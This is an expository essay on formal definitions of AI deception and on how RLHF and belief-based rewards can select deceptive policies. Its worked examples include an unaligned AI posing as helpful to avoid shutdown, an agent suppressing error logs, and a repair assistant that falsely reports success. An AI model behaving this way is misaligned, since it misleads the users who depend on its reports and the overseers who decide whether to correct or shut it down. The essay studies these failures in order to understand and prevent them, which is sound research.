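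The added link comes from earlier work on single decision-makers. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) use it to test whether a decision-maker would benefit from knowing a fact. They note that the fact cannot be a consequence of the decision, because the diagram would then contain a loop. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same restriction, so it cannot directly cover deception about whether installing a program will delete a user's files. It can cover deception about whether the program already contains the fault that would delete them.

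The AI has an incentive to deceive the human about V if it has an incentive to signal V and the human's decision at the equilibrium differs from the one they would make if they could see V, holding the AI's policy fixed. In the shutdown game, the human leaves every AI running but would shut down the unaligned half if they could see which those were, so the AI has an incentive to deceive. An AI that signalled its type accurately would also influence the human, but the human would make the same decision as if they could see its type.

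### Deception as a side effect

In the shutdown game, the AI gains from the human's mistake. The SmartVault game, which Ward and colleagues adapt from an example by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, removes this gain. A vault contains a diamond with probability 0.5, and only the AI can see inside. The AI can either state plainly whether the diamond is there or give an accurate prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand. It earns 1 for the coordinates and 0 for the plain statement. The human then guesses whether the diamond is there and earns 1 for a correct guess.

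At every equilibrium, the AI gives the coordinates and the human guesses correctly half the time. A plain, truthful statement would lead to a correct guess every time but would earn the AI less, so the AI has an incentive to influence the guess. This influence depends on the human's ignorance, because a human who could see into the vault would guess correctly whatever the AI did. The actual guesses differ from that informed human's guesses half the time. Under the definition, the AI therefore has an incentive to deceive the human about the diamond.

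"Incentive" has a looser meaning here than in ordinary use, because the AI earns the same whatever the human guesses. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe four reasons a player can have for preferring one action to another. One is a direct effect on the player's own payoff, the only one of the four that applies to the AI in SmartVault. Another is signalling, in which a player with useful information acts to draw a favourable response, as the unaligned AI does in the shutdown game.

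Everitt and colleagues make a similar distinction with their instrumental control incentive, which requires a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the thing the agent controls, to the agent's payoff. The shutdown game has such a path through the human's decision, but SmartVault does not. SmartVault also fails the condition, which Kenton and colleagues took from biology, that the receiver's response must benefit the signaller. Their definition therefore excludes SmartVault, although a definition inspired by it covers the case.

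In SmartVault, the reward depends only on which kind of answer the AI gives, not on what the human believes or guesses. A training signal therefore does not need to score beliefs to create an incentive to deceive in this sense. It can create one by favouring an action that happens to leave someone ignorant.

A small reward for informing the human would not remove the incentive either. Suppose the AI also received a bonus *r* whenever the human guessed correctly. It would then receive 1 + *r*/2 on average for giving the coordinates and *r* for a truthful plain statement, so it would speak plainly only if *r* were greater than 2.

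The incentive also depends on what else the AI could have done. If the coordinates were its only option in the game, it would have no inferior policy and no incentive to influence anyone, even though the human would know just as little.

### Hiding something one does not know

In the third game, an AI and a human are part of a nuclear command system. With probability *p*, an intelligence report predicts that another country is about to attack. Otherwise, it predicts no attack. The AI decides whether the report reaches the human, but it does not see the report's contents. The human then decides whether to launch a strike. The human earns 1 for launching when the report predicts an attack or holding back when it does not, and −1 otherwise. The AI earns 1 if the human holds back and −1 if the human launches, whatever the report predicts.

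The AI's choice depends on what the human would do without the report. If *p* is above 0.5, an uninformed human launches. At *p* = 0.6, withholding the report guarantees a launch and earns the AI −1, while delivering it leads to a launch 60% of the time and earns the AI −0.2 on average, so the AI delivers it. The AI has an incentive to signal the report's contents, because withholding them would have changed the human's decision, but it has no incentive to deceive, because the human makes the informed decision.

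If *p* is below 0.5, an uninformed human does not launch. At *p* = 0.4, the AI gets 1 for withholding the report and an average of 0.2 for delivering it, so it withholds the report. The human then fails to launch in the 40% of cases where the report would have led to a launch, and the AI has an incentive to deceive. At exactly 0.5, an uninformed human is indifferent, and Ward and colleagues find the incentive at only some equilibria.

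The AI's objective stays the same, but when the probability of an attack falls from just above one half to just below, the AI switches from informing the human to keeping the human uninformed. A developer who tested the system only when attacks seemed likely would see it deliver every report.

Antos and Pfeffer use the term "revealing-denying" for this pattern, in which a player controls whether information reaches someone else. The AI does not know what the report predicts, so it cannot be misrepresenting what it knows. The game is therefore an awkward case for any definition that refers to the speaker's own credence, as Chen and colleagues' condition (iii) does.

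### Truthful policies

Ward and colleagues define truthfulness by the same comparison. A policy truthfully signals V to the human if the human acts as though they had seen V, whichever best responses the other players make. The naive AI's policy in the shutdown game is truthful. So is the reverse policy, in which aligned AIs refuse to help and unaligned AIs help, because a human who knows the policy will shut down the helpful ones. Truthfulness in this sense depends on how well a policy informs someone who understands it, not on the ordinary meaning of the signals.

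Under this definition, if a player sees V before every decision, no one has an incentive to signal V to that player, and so no one has an incentive to deceive them about it. This is because adding a link that already exists leaves the game unchanged, so any influence in the original game remains in the new one.

If the AI's policy is truthful at an equilibrium, the AI has no incentive to deceive there. Ward and colleagues prove that in a two-player game where the AI has an incentive to signal V, it has an incentive to deceive the human about V if and only if its policy is not truthful. The equivalence can fail with more players because a truthful policy has to inform the human however the others respond. An AI's policy might inform the human at one equilibrium but fail to do so if a third player chose a different best response. That policy is not truthful, yet the AI has no incentive to deceive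 at that equilibrium.

Another theorem gives conditions under which a truthful policy is best for the target. It applies to two-player games in which the AI's decision affects the human's payoff only through the human's decision. In these games, a human who responds optimally does at least as well when the AI's policy is truthful as under any other policy. The proof uses the fact that seeing V cannot lower the best payoff the human can get, because the human can ignore it. A truthful policy leads the human to act as though they had seen V, so they do as well as they would if they had. In the shutdown game, the human's payoff is 1 under a truthful policy and 0 at the equilibrium. In SmartVault, the figures are 1 and 0.5.

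Ward and colleagues state the theorem's condition in terms of probabilities, requiring that once we know the human's decision, learning the AI's decision gives us no further information about the human's payoff. Taken literally, this excludes the shutdown game, because when a naive AI faces a human who leaves every AI running, knowing whether the AI helped is enough to know whether the human won or lost. But when they apply the theorem to the game, they check the arrows in the causal graph and find that every path from the AI's decision to the human's payoff goes through the human's decision. So the theorem covers their own example only if the condition is causal.

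The condition is also restrictive. In the shutdown game, the human's payoff leaves out the value of the help itself, although an unaligned AI that poses as helpful does help. Suppose each helpful act is worth *h* to the human, whatever happens afterwards. An AI that always helps is then worth *h* on average, and a naive one is worth 1 + *h*/2. If *h* is greater than 2, the human does better with the AI that always helps, even though it conceals its type. The theorem does not apply here because the AI's decision now affects the human's payoff directly.

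### Uninformed or misled

In each game so far, the human has lost something by not knowing the truth, but it is less clear that the human has a false belief. The table shows the human's situation at the equilibria where the AI has an incentive to deceive, with *p* = 0.4 in the report game.

| Game | AI's payoff depends on the human's decision | AI knows the hidden fact | Human's credence before the AI acts | Human's credence afterwards | Human's average payoff (if informed) |
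|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | Yes | Yes | 0.5 that the AI is aligned | 0.5 | 0 (1) |
| SmartVault | No | Yes | 0.5 that the diamond is there | 0.5 | 0.5 (1) |
| Withheld report | Yes | No | 0.4 that the report predicts an attack | 0.4 | 0.2 (1) |

The AI's action does not change the human's credence in any of the three games. In the shutdown game, aligned and unaligned AIs both always help, so by Bayes's rule, a human who sees an AI help should still give a probability of 0.5 to its being aligned. By Fallis and Lewis's standard, the AI keeps the human uninformed but does not mislead them, because the human's probabilities are as accurate as they were before.

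We should expect this when interests conflict. In *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, Davis considers a sender who is rewarded whenever the receiver predicts badly. If the signals correlated with the facts in a way the receiver could use, the sender would gain by changing its signals to remove that correlation, so the signals would end up carrying no information.

Users who know that the repair assistant always reports success likewise keep a credence of 0.6 that a program works. Suppose the assistant earns a reward whenever the user installs the program, and the user would not install it after a report of failure. At a credence of 0.6, the user installs every program, including the four in ten that do not work. The assistant therefore has an incentive to deceive by Ward and colleagues' definition.

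The credences do not change because, at an equilibrium, the human responds as well as possible to the AI's actual policy. Hammond and colleagues, who use similar models of games, assume that the structure of the game is common knowledge among the players. The first users of a new AI system lack such knowledge. If they expected unaligned AIs to act openly, they would be certain that a helpful AI was aligned, and an unaligned AI that acted helpfully would badly mislead them.

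The definition treats that person and the one at even odds alike, because they act in the same way. Leaving a helpful AI running is a best response for anyone with a credence of at least 0.5 that it is aligned. Whether they have a false belief then depends on what counts as believing. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) gives a later definition that also requires intention. It counts someone as believing a statement if they act as though they knew it was true and would have acted differently had they known it was false. By that standard, the human at even odds believes that every AI is aligned, and is wrong about half of them, but judged by credences the human has no such belief.

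If only four AIs in ten are aligned, the AI does mislead the human at equilibrium. If every unaligned AI posed as helpful, the human would shut down helpful AIs too, and posing would give an unaligned AI a payoff of −11, less than the −9 for acting openly. At equilibrium, two thirds of unaligned AIs pose as helpful, and the human leaves one helpful AI in ten running, which makes posing worth exactly as much as acting openly. Half of the helpful AIs are then aligned, so seeing an AI help raises the human's credence that it is aligned from 0.4 to 0.5, which is further from the truth when the AI is unaligned.

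Ward and colleagues' definition gives the same result in both versions of the game. It identifies decisions that a person would have made differently had they known the truth, whether they have a false belief or merely lack information. It is therefore broader than definitions that require the behaviour to cause false beliefs.

### What the breadth buys and costs

Ward and colleagues regard this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. It is useful for assurance because a developer who could show that a system had no incentive to deceive in this sense would have ruled out harmful silence and withheld information as well as false statements, without having to establish what the system believed. That high standard may be right for safety-critical uses. The weakness is that a developer who gets a positive result learns little about the kind of behaviour involved. The system could be hiding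 its aims to avoid shutdown, or it could be giving accurate answers that are too technical.

They suggest two ways to narrow the definition. One is to separate intentional from unintentional deception by asking whether the AI influences the target because doing so serves its objective, or only as a side effect. SmartVault would then count as unintentional. The shutdown game and the withheld report would still count as intentional, since the AI's payoff in both depends on what the human decides.

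The other is to require honesty instead of truthfulness. An honest system accurately signals what it has observed, while a truthful one accurately signals the facts. An AI that withholds a report it has not read would then no longer count as deceptive. Ward and colleagues point out that honesty gives weaker assurance, because a system could satisfy some definitions of it while manipulating its own beliefs. Similarly, the repair assistant could avoid ever running tests so that it never observed a failure it would have to report.

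The definition is also too narrow, because an AI counts as having an incentive to signal V only if it loses all its influence over the decision once the target sees V. Suppose the repair assistant's report hides failures but also tells the user which of several files to install. A user who could see whether the repair worked would still need the report to find the right file, so the assistant would keep some influence. Under the definition, it would then have no incentive to signal whether the repair worked, and hence none to deceive the user about it. A guarantee based on the definition would therefore miss some reports that both inform and mislead. Ward and colleagues require the influence to disappear because they see no clear way to separate two such purposes without modelling beliefs explicitly.

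Whether an AI has an incentive to deceive under this definition can also depend on which equilibrium one examines. Ward and colleagues state that when an attack is unlikely, the AI in the third game has an incentive to deceive at any equilibrium. But the human's policy might be not to launch even after reading a report that predicted an attack. If the AI never delivers a report, this policy does not lower the human's payoff, so it can be part of an equilibrium. Against such a human, the AI earns 1 whatever it does. It has no inferior policy, so by the definition it has no incentive to influence the human and therefore none to deceive them. Ward and colleagues plan to restrict the definition to more rational equilibria, such as perfect Bayesian equilibria, which would exclude a human who ignores a report they have read.

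Even with that restriction, the definition is binary. Any difference between the actual and the informed decision counts if it has a nonzero probability. An AI whose policy leads to the wrong decision once in a million cases has an incentive to deceive, and so does the AI in the shutdown game, where the human decides wrongly half the time. To choose between two imperfect rewards, a developer would also need to know how often each leads to a decision that the truth would have changed, and how much harm those decisions do.

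## How a reward for what listeners believe selects deceptive policies

In Ward and colleagues' games, the players already respond to each other as well as they can. Training moves a policy toward such a response in many small steps and may never reach it. Each step depends on the scores of outputs the model has just produced. Following these steps shows when a reward for what listeners believe makes false reports more common, and by how much.

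### What the update responds to

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, study REINFORCE, the most basic of the policy-gradient methods, the family that made RLHF popular for language models. The model produces a response *y* to a prompt *x* and receives a reward *r*. The method then changes the model's parameters by

η · *r* · ∇ log *p*(*y* | *x*)

Here *p* is the probability that the model gives to the response, the gradient ∇ points in the direction that raises log *p* fastest, and η scales the step. Doubling the reward doubles the step. Because the probabilities of all responses sum to one, raising the probability of one response lowers the combined probability of the others. Over many samples, responses that earn more than the average reward gain probability and the rest lose it.

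Suppose the reward is the user's credence that a repair works, and the user has only the assistant's report to go by. Write *b*(*m*) for the user's credence after a report *m*, and *s* for whether the repair worked. The average reward of a policy π is then

Σ*ₛ* P(*s*) Σ*ₘ* π(*m* | *s*) *b*(*m*)

The reward *b*(*m*) is the same whether *m* is true or false, so the highest-scoring policy gives the report that produces the highest credence, whatever *s* is. The truth can affect the score only by affecting how the user responds, for instance if the user runs the program and it crashes.

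A computer program that checks answers can create the same problem. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) analyse training with a fixed checker that accepts every correct answer but also some wrong ones. The average reward is the proportion of answers accepted, so a wrong answer that passes counts as much as a correct one. Suppose acceptance rises from 50 to 70 per cent during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20 to 50 per cent. The reward rises, but the proportion of correct answers falls from 40 to 35 per cent. Moya and colleagues prove that no analysis of the prompts, answers and verdicts alone can distinguish such a decline from real improvement.

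### A reward equal to the user's credence

Suppose again that six repairs in ten work, and that the user knows this. The user also assumes that reports are true 90 per cent of the time, whether the repair worked or not. By Bayes's rule, the user's credence that the repair works is

- after a report of success, (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.931
- after a report of failure, (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.143

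If the reward equals this credence, an assistant that always reports honestly averages 0.6 × 0.931 + 0.4 × 0.143 = 0.616, while one that always reports success averages 0.931. The whole difference comes from the failed repairs, where a false report earns 0.788 more than a true one.

Some assistants fall between these two policies and report success after a fraction *q* of their failures. Their average reward is 0.616 + 0.315*q*, so every additional false report raises it by the same amount. Training can therefore move from honesty to a fully deceptive policy gradually. If the assistant occasionally reports success after a failure, each update can make such reports slightly more common.

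At the end of this process, the user has a credence of 0.931 that each repair works, including the four in ten that do not. These false beliefs are systematic and raise the reward, as outcome-based definitions require. The policy that produces them is also very simple, because an assistant that always reports success doesn't need to know which repairs failed.

Occasional checking weakens the incentive to deceive but does not reverse it. Suppose the user tests one program in ten and always finds out whether it works. When a test reveals a failed repair, the user's credence that it worked drops to zero, whatever the assistant reported. A false report of success then earns an average of 0.709 more than an honest report of failure, instead of 0.788. To make honest reports earn more at this rate of testing, the developer would have to subtract more than 7.1 whenever a test exposed a false report,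 even though the reward itself never exceeds 1. With such a penalty, the training signal would also depend on whether the user's belief was true.

### When the evaluator sees only part of the work

The user in this example reads one sentence about one fact, but *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses agents that work through several steps. The agent observes everything, while a human sees only some of what happens, such as the contents of a log file. The human watches two runs and chooses the one they think is better, and RLHF uses these choices to train the agent.

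Each run has a true return, *G*, which is its total value by the human's own standards. The human sees only part of the run, so they cannot calculate *G*. Instead, they assign a probability to each sequence of events that could have produced the log and take the weighted average of the returns, called the observed return, *G*_obs. When comparing two runs, the human is more likely to choose one the further its observed return exceeds the other's, following the same S-shaped curve that standard RLHF assumes.

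Standard RLHF mistakenly treats these choices as though the human had seen everything. Lang and colleagues show that, with unlimited comparisons, the reward model then learns the observed return instead of the true one, up to a constant, assuming the same events always produce the same log. Let *J* be a policy's average true return and *J*_obs its average observed return. RLHF selects for the policy with the highest *J*_obs, which is the one whose runs look best on average to someone reading the log.

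The human in this model knows exactly what they want, so all the errors come from what they cannot see. Lang and colleagues separate these errors by direction:

- The overestimation error, *E*⁺, is the amount by which a run looks better than it is, or zero if it does not.
- The underestimation error, *E*⁻, is the amount by which a run looks worse than it is, or zero if it does not.

They then define two kinds of undesirable behaviour relative to a reference policy. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its average overestimation error and its observed return are both higher than the reference policy's. Lang and colleagues base this on Park and colleagues' definition, with higher observed return as the outcome that the false beliefs serve. A policy shows *overjustification* if its average underestimation error and its true return are both lower than the reference policy's. They compare this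 to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting on last week's work, which leaves the supervisor better informed but takes up the time for a more useful discussion of what to do next.

The repair assistant fits the definition of deceptive inflation if we count a working repair as a return of 1, a failed one as 0, and the report as a line in the log. An honest assistant has an average overestimation error of 0.057, because the user still has a credence of 0.143 that a failed repair worked. Always reporting success raises the error to 0.372 and the observed return from 0.616 to 0.931, while the true return stays at 0.6.

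### What the theorem guarantees

Lang and colleagues' main theorem covers cases where RLHF selects the wrong policy. If no policy has both the highest observed return and the highest true return, the policy RLHF selects must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both, relative to the policy with the highest true return.

The proof uses the fact that *E*⁺ − *E*⁻ equals *J*_obs − *J* for any policy, since both measure how much better the policy looks than it is. The selected policy has a higher *J*_obs and a lower *J* than the truly best policy, so its difference is larger. It must therefore have a higher *E*⁺, a lower *E*⁻, or both. A higher *E*⁺ combined with the higher *J*_obs is deceptive inflation, and a lower *E*⁻ combined with the lower *J* is overjustification.

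Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* that a worse policy can look optimal only if evaluation errors in its favour make up for the true return it loses. If its true return is 2 lower than the best policy's, the evaluation must overstate its return by at least 2 more than it overstates the best policy's.

In this form, the theorem is close to arithmetic, and something similar would hold for any faulty measure of performance. It is relevant to deception because the faulty measure here is a person's belief. The theorem shows what must be true if RLHF selects the wrong policy, but not that RLHF will do so. Even if it does, the policy need not be deceptive, because overjustification can leave the human with more accurate beliefs.

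One of Lang and colleagues' examples has two pairs of possible outcomes, and the human can't tell the outcomes within a pair apart. Suppose, for illustration, that the first pair is worth 10 and −100, and the second 6 and 4. If the human thinks both outcomes in a pair are equally likely, the first pair looks worth −45 and the second 5. RLHF therefore selects a policy that produces the outcome worth 6 instead of the one worth 10, because the latter looks the same as the one worth −100. The policy is wrong even though the human slightly underestimates its result.

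Conversely, in another version of the example, the selected policy is the best one available, but the human overestimates how good it is. The repair assistant is similar. Its reports do not change how many repairs work, so the true return from always reporting success is no lower than from honest reporting, and the theorem does not apply. It would apply if false reports lowered the true return enough to make honest reporting the better policy, for example because installing a broken program did damage.

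Lang and colleagues concede that real people do not choose as they do in the model, but call the assumption optimistic because real evaluators will probably do at least as badly. In one example, RLHF cannot reach the best policy however the human answers the comparisons. The best action usually has the same visible result as a worse action, but occasionally has that of a third action. The human cannot tell the best action from the worse one when their visible results match, so RLHF selects either the worse action, which always produces that result, or the third one.

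### Hiding an error message

Lang and colleagues illustrate deceptive inflation with an agent that installs software. It first installs the drivers for a graphics card, for a reward of 1. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on the card. Success adds 10 to the reward and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that suppresses error messages. If the installation then fails, the log shows nothing about CUDA, and the human, who dislikes hidden failures, counts an additional loss of *r*.

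If a log mentions only the drivers, the agent may have stopped after installing them, or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed and hidden the error. Let *p*_H be the probability that the human assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows the returns when *r* is 1 and *p*_H is 0.5.

| What happens after the drivers | What the log shows | True return | Observed return |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA installs | Drivers and CUDA installed | 11 | 11 |
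| CUDA fails and the agent logs the error | Drivers installed, CUDA error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA fails and the agent hides the error | Drivers installed | −5 | −2 |
| The agent stops | Drivers installed | 1 | −2 |

The human is suspicious of the short log, but not enough. A hidden failure is worse than an open one, but it looks better to the human because they think the agent may have sensibly stopped.

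If CUDA installs successfully half the time, an agent that logs its errors has an average true and observed return of 3.5. An agent that hides them has a lower true return, 3.0, but a higher observed return, 4.5, so RLHF selects it. Hiding the errors raises the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, which is deceptive inflation.

Hiding errors looks better as long as *p*_H is below 5/(5 + *r*), whatever the chance that the installation succeeds. With *r* = 1, the human must be more than five-sixths sure that a silent log conceals a failure before RLHF favours open logging. The threshold falls if the human minds hidden failures more, and at *r* = 5 it is one half.

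More suspicion can also lead RLHF to select a worse policy. Suppose CUDA installs only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, for a return of 1. But if *p*_H is 0.9, stopping looks like a hidden failure and has an observed return of −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and hiding the errors has an observed return of −2.86. Trying with open logging has a true and observed return of −2.5, so RLHF selects it. Every line in the log is true, but this is overjustification, because the agent makes an attempt that will probably fail so that it won't look as though it had made one in secret.

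A policy can also hide problems it did not cause. In another of Lang and colleagues' examples, a run sometimes begins in a bad state by chance. RLHF can select a policy that gives up later rewards to keep the human from noticing.

### Telling the algorithm what the evaluator believed

Part of the problem is that standard RLHF interprets the human's choices incorrectly, so an obvious remedy is to correct that interpretation. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, illustrate this with an early RLHF experiment on a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of it, so they rewarded the wrong movement. An algorithm given the evaluators' beliefs could attribute their approval to grasping the ball.

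Lang, Foote and colleagues tested this on the CUDA task and on a second task, in which an agent installs Python and then, optionally, the NumPy library. The default log records only errors, so it looks the same whether the agent installs NumPy successfully or doesn't try. A verbose mode also records successes, but the human dislikes the long output. The researchers compared standard RLHF with an "aware" version given the simulated human's exact beliefs. All four settings used a penalty of 1 for hiding errors or for verbose output.

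| Task and chance of success | Human's belief about a silent log | Standard RLHF selects | Aware RLHF selects | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 0.5 | 0.5 that it hides a failure | Hiding errors | Hiding errors | Logging errors |
| CUDA, 0.1 | 0.9 that it hides a failure | Trying CUDA with open logging | Stopping after the drivers | Stopping after the drivers |
| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.9 that NumPy is installed | Skipping NumPy | Installing with default logging | Installing with default logging |
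| NumPy, 0.5 | 0.1 that NumPy is installed | Installing with verbose logging | Installing with default logging | Installing with default logging |

Standard RLHF missed the best policy in all four settings. Of the policies it chose instead, hiding errors was deceptive inflation, while verbose logging and openly logging the hopeless CUDA installation were overjustification. Skipping NumPy was both deceptive inflation and overjustification. Aware RLHF found the best policy in three of the four settings.

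In the setting where it failed, the human's choices did not contain enough information. When CUDA installs successfully, the log looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages. The algorithm can therefore infer only the average value of these two kinds of success from the choices. It can give a very high value to success with suppressed errors, as long as it gives a correspondingly low value to success without suppression. An agent trained on such values will suppress error messages. The same ambiguity exists in the other CUDA setting, and Lang and colleagues attribute the good result there to luck. Only the NumPy task has no such ambiguity, so their theory explains two of the three successes.

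In these small demonstrations, the simulated human was a formula, and the algorithm had the exact probability of each choice for all 28 pairs of possible runs. When the researchers varied the penalty and the human's beliefs, standard RLHF switched policies exactly where the calculations predicted in the CUDA task, and matched the predictions in all but four cases in the NumPy task.

Applying the remedy to real evaluators requires knowing what they believe. Lang and colleagues prove that, where there is no ambiguity, small errors in modeling the human's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns. But they acknowledge that nobody forms a probability for every sequence of events behind a long log. Lang and Forré therefore describe beliefs in terms of features, such as how far the evaluator thinks a run achieved its purpose. They show that the model of the evaluator need not be exact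 if it can represent everything the true model can. Their proposal to build such models from existing AI systems is still theoretical.

### An evaluator who knows the policy

Observed and true returns also coincide, without any change to the algorithm, if the human knows the agent's policy and reasons ideally about it. For example, a human who knows that the agent hides CUDA errors treats a silent log as a certain failure and values it at −5. The agent's observed return then falls from 4.5 to its true return of 3.0, and the human correctly rates open logging higher, at 3.5.

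Lang and colleagues prove that this holds in general. An ideal reasoner who knows the policy may misjudge particular runs, but across all runs the estimates average out to the true return. Such a person could even judge the policy without watching it, by working out how well it would do. Lang and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since it requires complete knowledge of the policy and the environment. The result is still useful because it shows that an incomplete view makes observed and true returns diverge on average only when the human is also wrong about how the agent behaves.

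### The premises of the claim

The argument that a belief-scored signal selects for deceptive policies therefore needs five premises:

1. The listener's beliefs respond to the system's messages.
2. The signal rewards a given belief whether or not it is true.
3. In some situations, a true message earns less than a false one.
4. The listener does not adapt to the policy as it changes.
5. Training is able to find the deceptive policy.

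If users ignore the repair assistant's reports, their credence stays at 0.6 and every report gets the same reward. If the signal rewards accurate beliefs instead, it can favour honesty. Most disputes about real systems will concern the remaining premises, which are matters of degree.

The better the system is at its task, the less often a true message earns less than a false one. Suppose 99 repairs in 100 work, and the user knows this and trusts reports as before. A report of failure now lowers the user's credence that the repair worked only to 0.917, because the user suspects the report is wrong. Always reporting success then adds less than 0.001 to the average reward, compared with 0.315 when four repairs in ten fail. A reward for a given belief therefore favours deception most strongly on tasks that the system often fails and the user cannot check.

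A false report increases the reward only while listeners believe it, so it matters whether they adapt. Once users learn that the assistant always reports success, their credence returns to 0.6, slightly less than the honest assistant earned from the original users. In RLHF, however, the language model trains against a reward model fitted to past ratings, which stays the same as the language model changes. The reward model therefore behaves like a listener who does not adapt until the developer collects new ratings, and new ratings help only if the raters have noticed the change in the language model. If users adapt only after each update, the next false report of success can still earn more than an honest report of failure, because it still leaves them more confident.

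### Whether training finds the policy

Training reinforces only the responses the model tries, and rare ones gain probability slowly even when it tries them. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) shows that, for a simplified policy that adjusts each response separately, the rate at which a response's probability changes is proportional to its current probability, among other factors. In the repair example, with only two possible reports and the same simplification, an assistant that starts by misreporting one failure in 1,000 takes about nine times as long to reach the point of misreporting half of them as an assistant that starts at one in 100.

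Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu find a sharper limit for long responses. If the starting model already produces a rewarded response with reasonable probability, policy-gradient training can quickly make it the most likely response. If the model is hardly more likely to produce it than if it chose words at random, the number of attempts needed can grow exponentially with the response's length. This exponential growth applies when the reward comes only at the end, and rewarding each correct step can prevent it.

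Limited exploration therefore protects better against elaborate deception than against simple deception. An assistant might never happen to produce a long fabricated test record that is consistent in every detail. But it already says "the repair works" after every success, so training only has to make it say the same short sentence after failures.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the policy that is optimal under the usual penalty for moving far from the starting model. This policy multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(β*r*), where *r* is the reward and a higher β means a weaker penalty, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. For any behaviour that a response either shows or does not, the change in frequency is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the starting frequency. If the starting model almost never shows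 the behaviour, the change is therefore small unless the penalty is weak or the reward differs greatly between responses that show the behaviour and those that do not.

Applying this formula to the repair assistant gives the following frequencies of false reports after failed repairs.

| False reports before training | After training, β = 5 | After training, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 98% | Nearly 100% |
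| 1 in 100 | 34% | 96% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 21% |
| Never | 0% | 0% |

With the stronger penalty, an assistant that almost never misreports its failures stays mostly honest, although the reward favours lying just as much as before. With the weaker penalty, a misreporting rate of one in 10,000 grows to about one in five. Only a starting probability of exactly zero gives complete protection. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that, under this kind of penalty, the trained policy cannot produce a response to which the starting model gives zero probability. Language models rarely give any response zero probability, especially an ordinary sentence.

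The penalty does not distinguish honest changes from dishonest ones, so it would hold back an assistant learning to admit its failures as much as one learning to hide them. Moya and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about automatic checkers. Such a penalty uses no information about which answers are correct, so it cannot guarantee fewer accepted errors without also losing correct answers.

Its protection also weakens if the developer repeatedly replaces the starting model with the latest trained one. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) shows that these resets have the same effect on the optimal policy as a weaker penalty. In the table, two full rounds of training at β = 5, with a reset in between, would raise an assistant's rate of false reports from 1 per cent to 34 per cent and then to 96 per cent, the same final rate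 as after one round at β = 10. This equivalence may not hold if training stops before reaching the optimal policy. In that paper's experiments, resets and a weaker penalty led to similar reward-model scores, but resets produced significantly better results by the true measure.

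## Rewards on listeners' beliefs that favour truth

A reward for accurate beliefs is a counterexample to the claim that any reward based on a listener's beliefs selects for deceptive policies. Suppose the repair assistant has the same trusting user, whose credence that the repair succeeded is 0.931 after a report of success and 0.143 after a report of failure, but the reward is now one minus the squared error of that credence.

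An assistant that reports honestly now receives an average reward of 0.989, and one that always reports success averages 0.650. The difference comes entirely from the failed repairs, where an honest report receives 0.980 and a false one 0.133. A false report therefore lowers the assistant's reward by about 0.85, whereas it raised the reward by about 0.79 when the reward equalled the user's credence. The same small updates that made false reports more common under the old reward would make them rarer under this one.

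### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who gives an event a probability *p* can't expect to do better than by forecasting *p*, and strictly proper if every other forecast has a lower expected score. Under the squared-error rule, the expected score of a forecast *b* is

1 − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*b* − *p*)²

The term *p*(1 − *p*) depends only on how uncertain the event is. The last term is a penalty that is zero only when *b* equals *p*, so the rule is strictly proper.

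Some natural measures of accuracy are not proper. Suppose the score is one minus the absolute difference between forecast and truth. If *p* is 0.6, a forecast of 0.6 has an expected score of 0.52, but a forecast of 1 has an expected score of 0.60. A speaker rewarded this way would do best to make listeners certain of anything more likely than not.

In the repair example, the user makes the forecast and the assistant receives the score. A strictly proper rule therefore favours reports that make the user's credence match the true frequency of success within each group of cases the assistant can't tell apart. If the assistant can tell which repairs failed, it does best by reporting each one correctly. If it can't, and "success" and "failure" are its only possible reports, it scores 0.650 for always reporting success and 0.551 for always reporting failure. The accuracy reward then selects for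 an assistant that leaves its user badly overconfident. Adding a third report, "six in ten repairs like this work", would solve the problem, because the assistant would score 0.76 if the user took it at face value.

### A listener who knows the policy

These figures are for a user who keeps trusting the reports. An ideal reasoner who knows the policy has credences that are right on average, as in Lang and colleagues' analysis. If the user is such a reasoner, their credences average 0.6 under any policy, so a reward equal to the user's credence favours neither honesty nor constant reports of success.

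A speaker can still gain from such a listener if the reward depends on the listener's decision. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) give the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whatever the truth. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, for instance which forensic tests to order, but must by law report the full result honestly. The judge knows how the prosecutor chose to investigate.

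The judge acquits everyone if there is no investigation, and convicts 30 per cent of defendants if the investigation always reveals the truth. The prosecutor's best choice is an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Of 100 defendants, it incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge's credence that an incriminated defendant is guilty is then exactly 0.5, just enough to convict, so the judge convicts 60 per cent.

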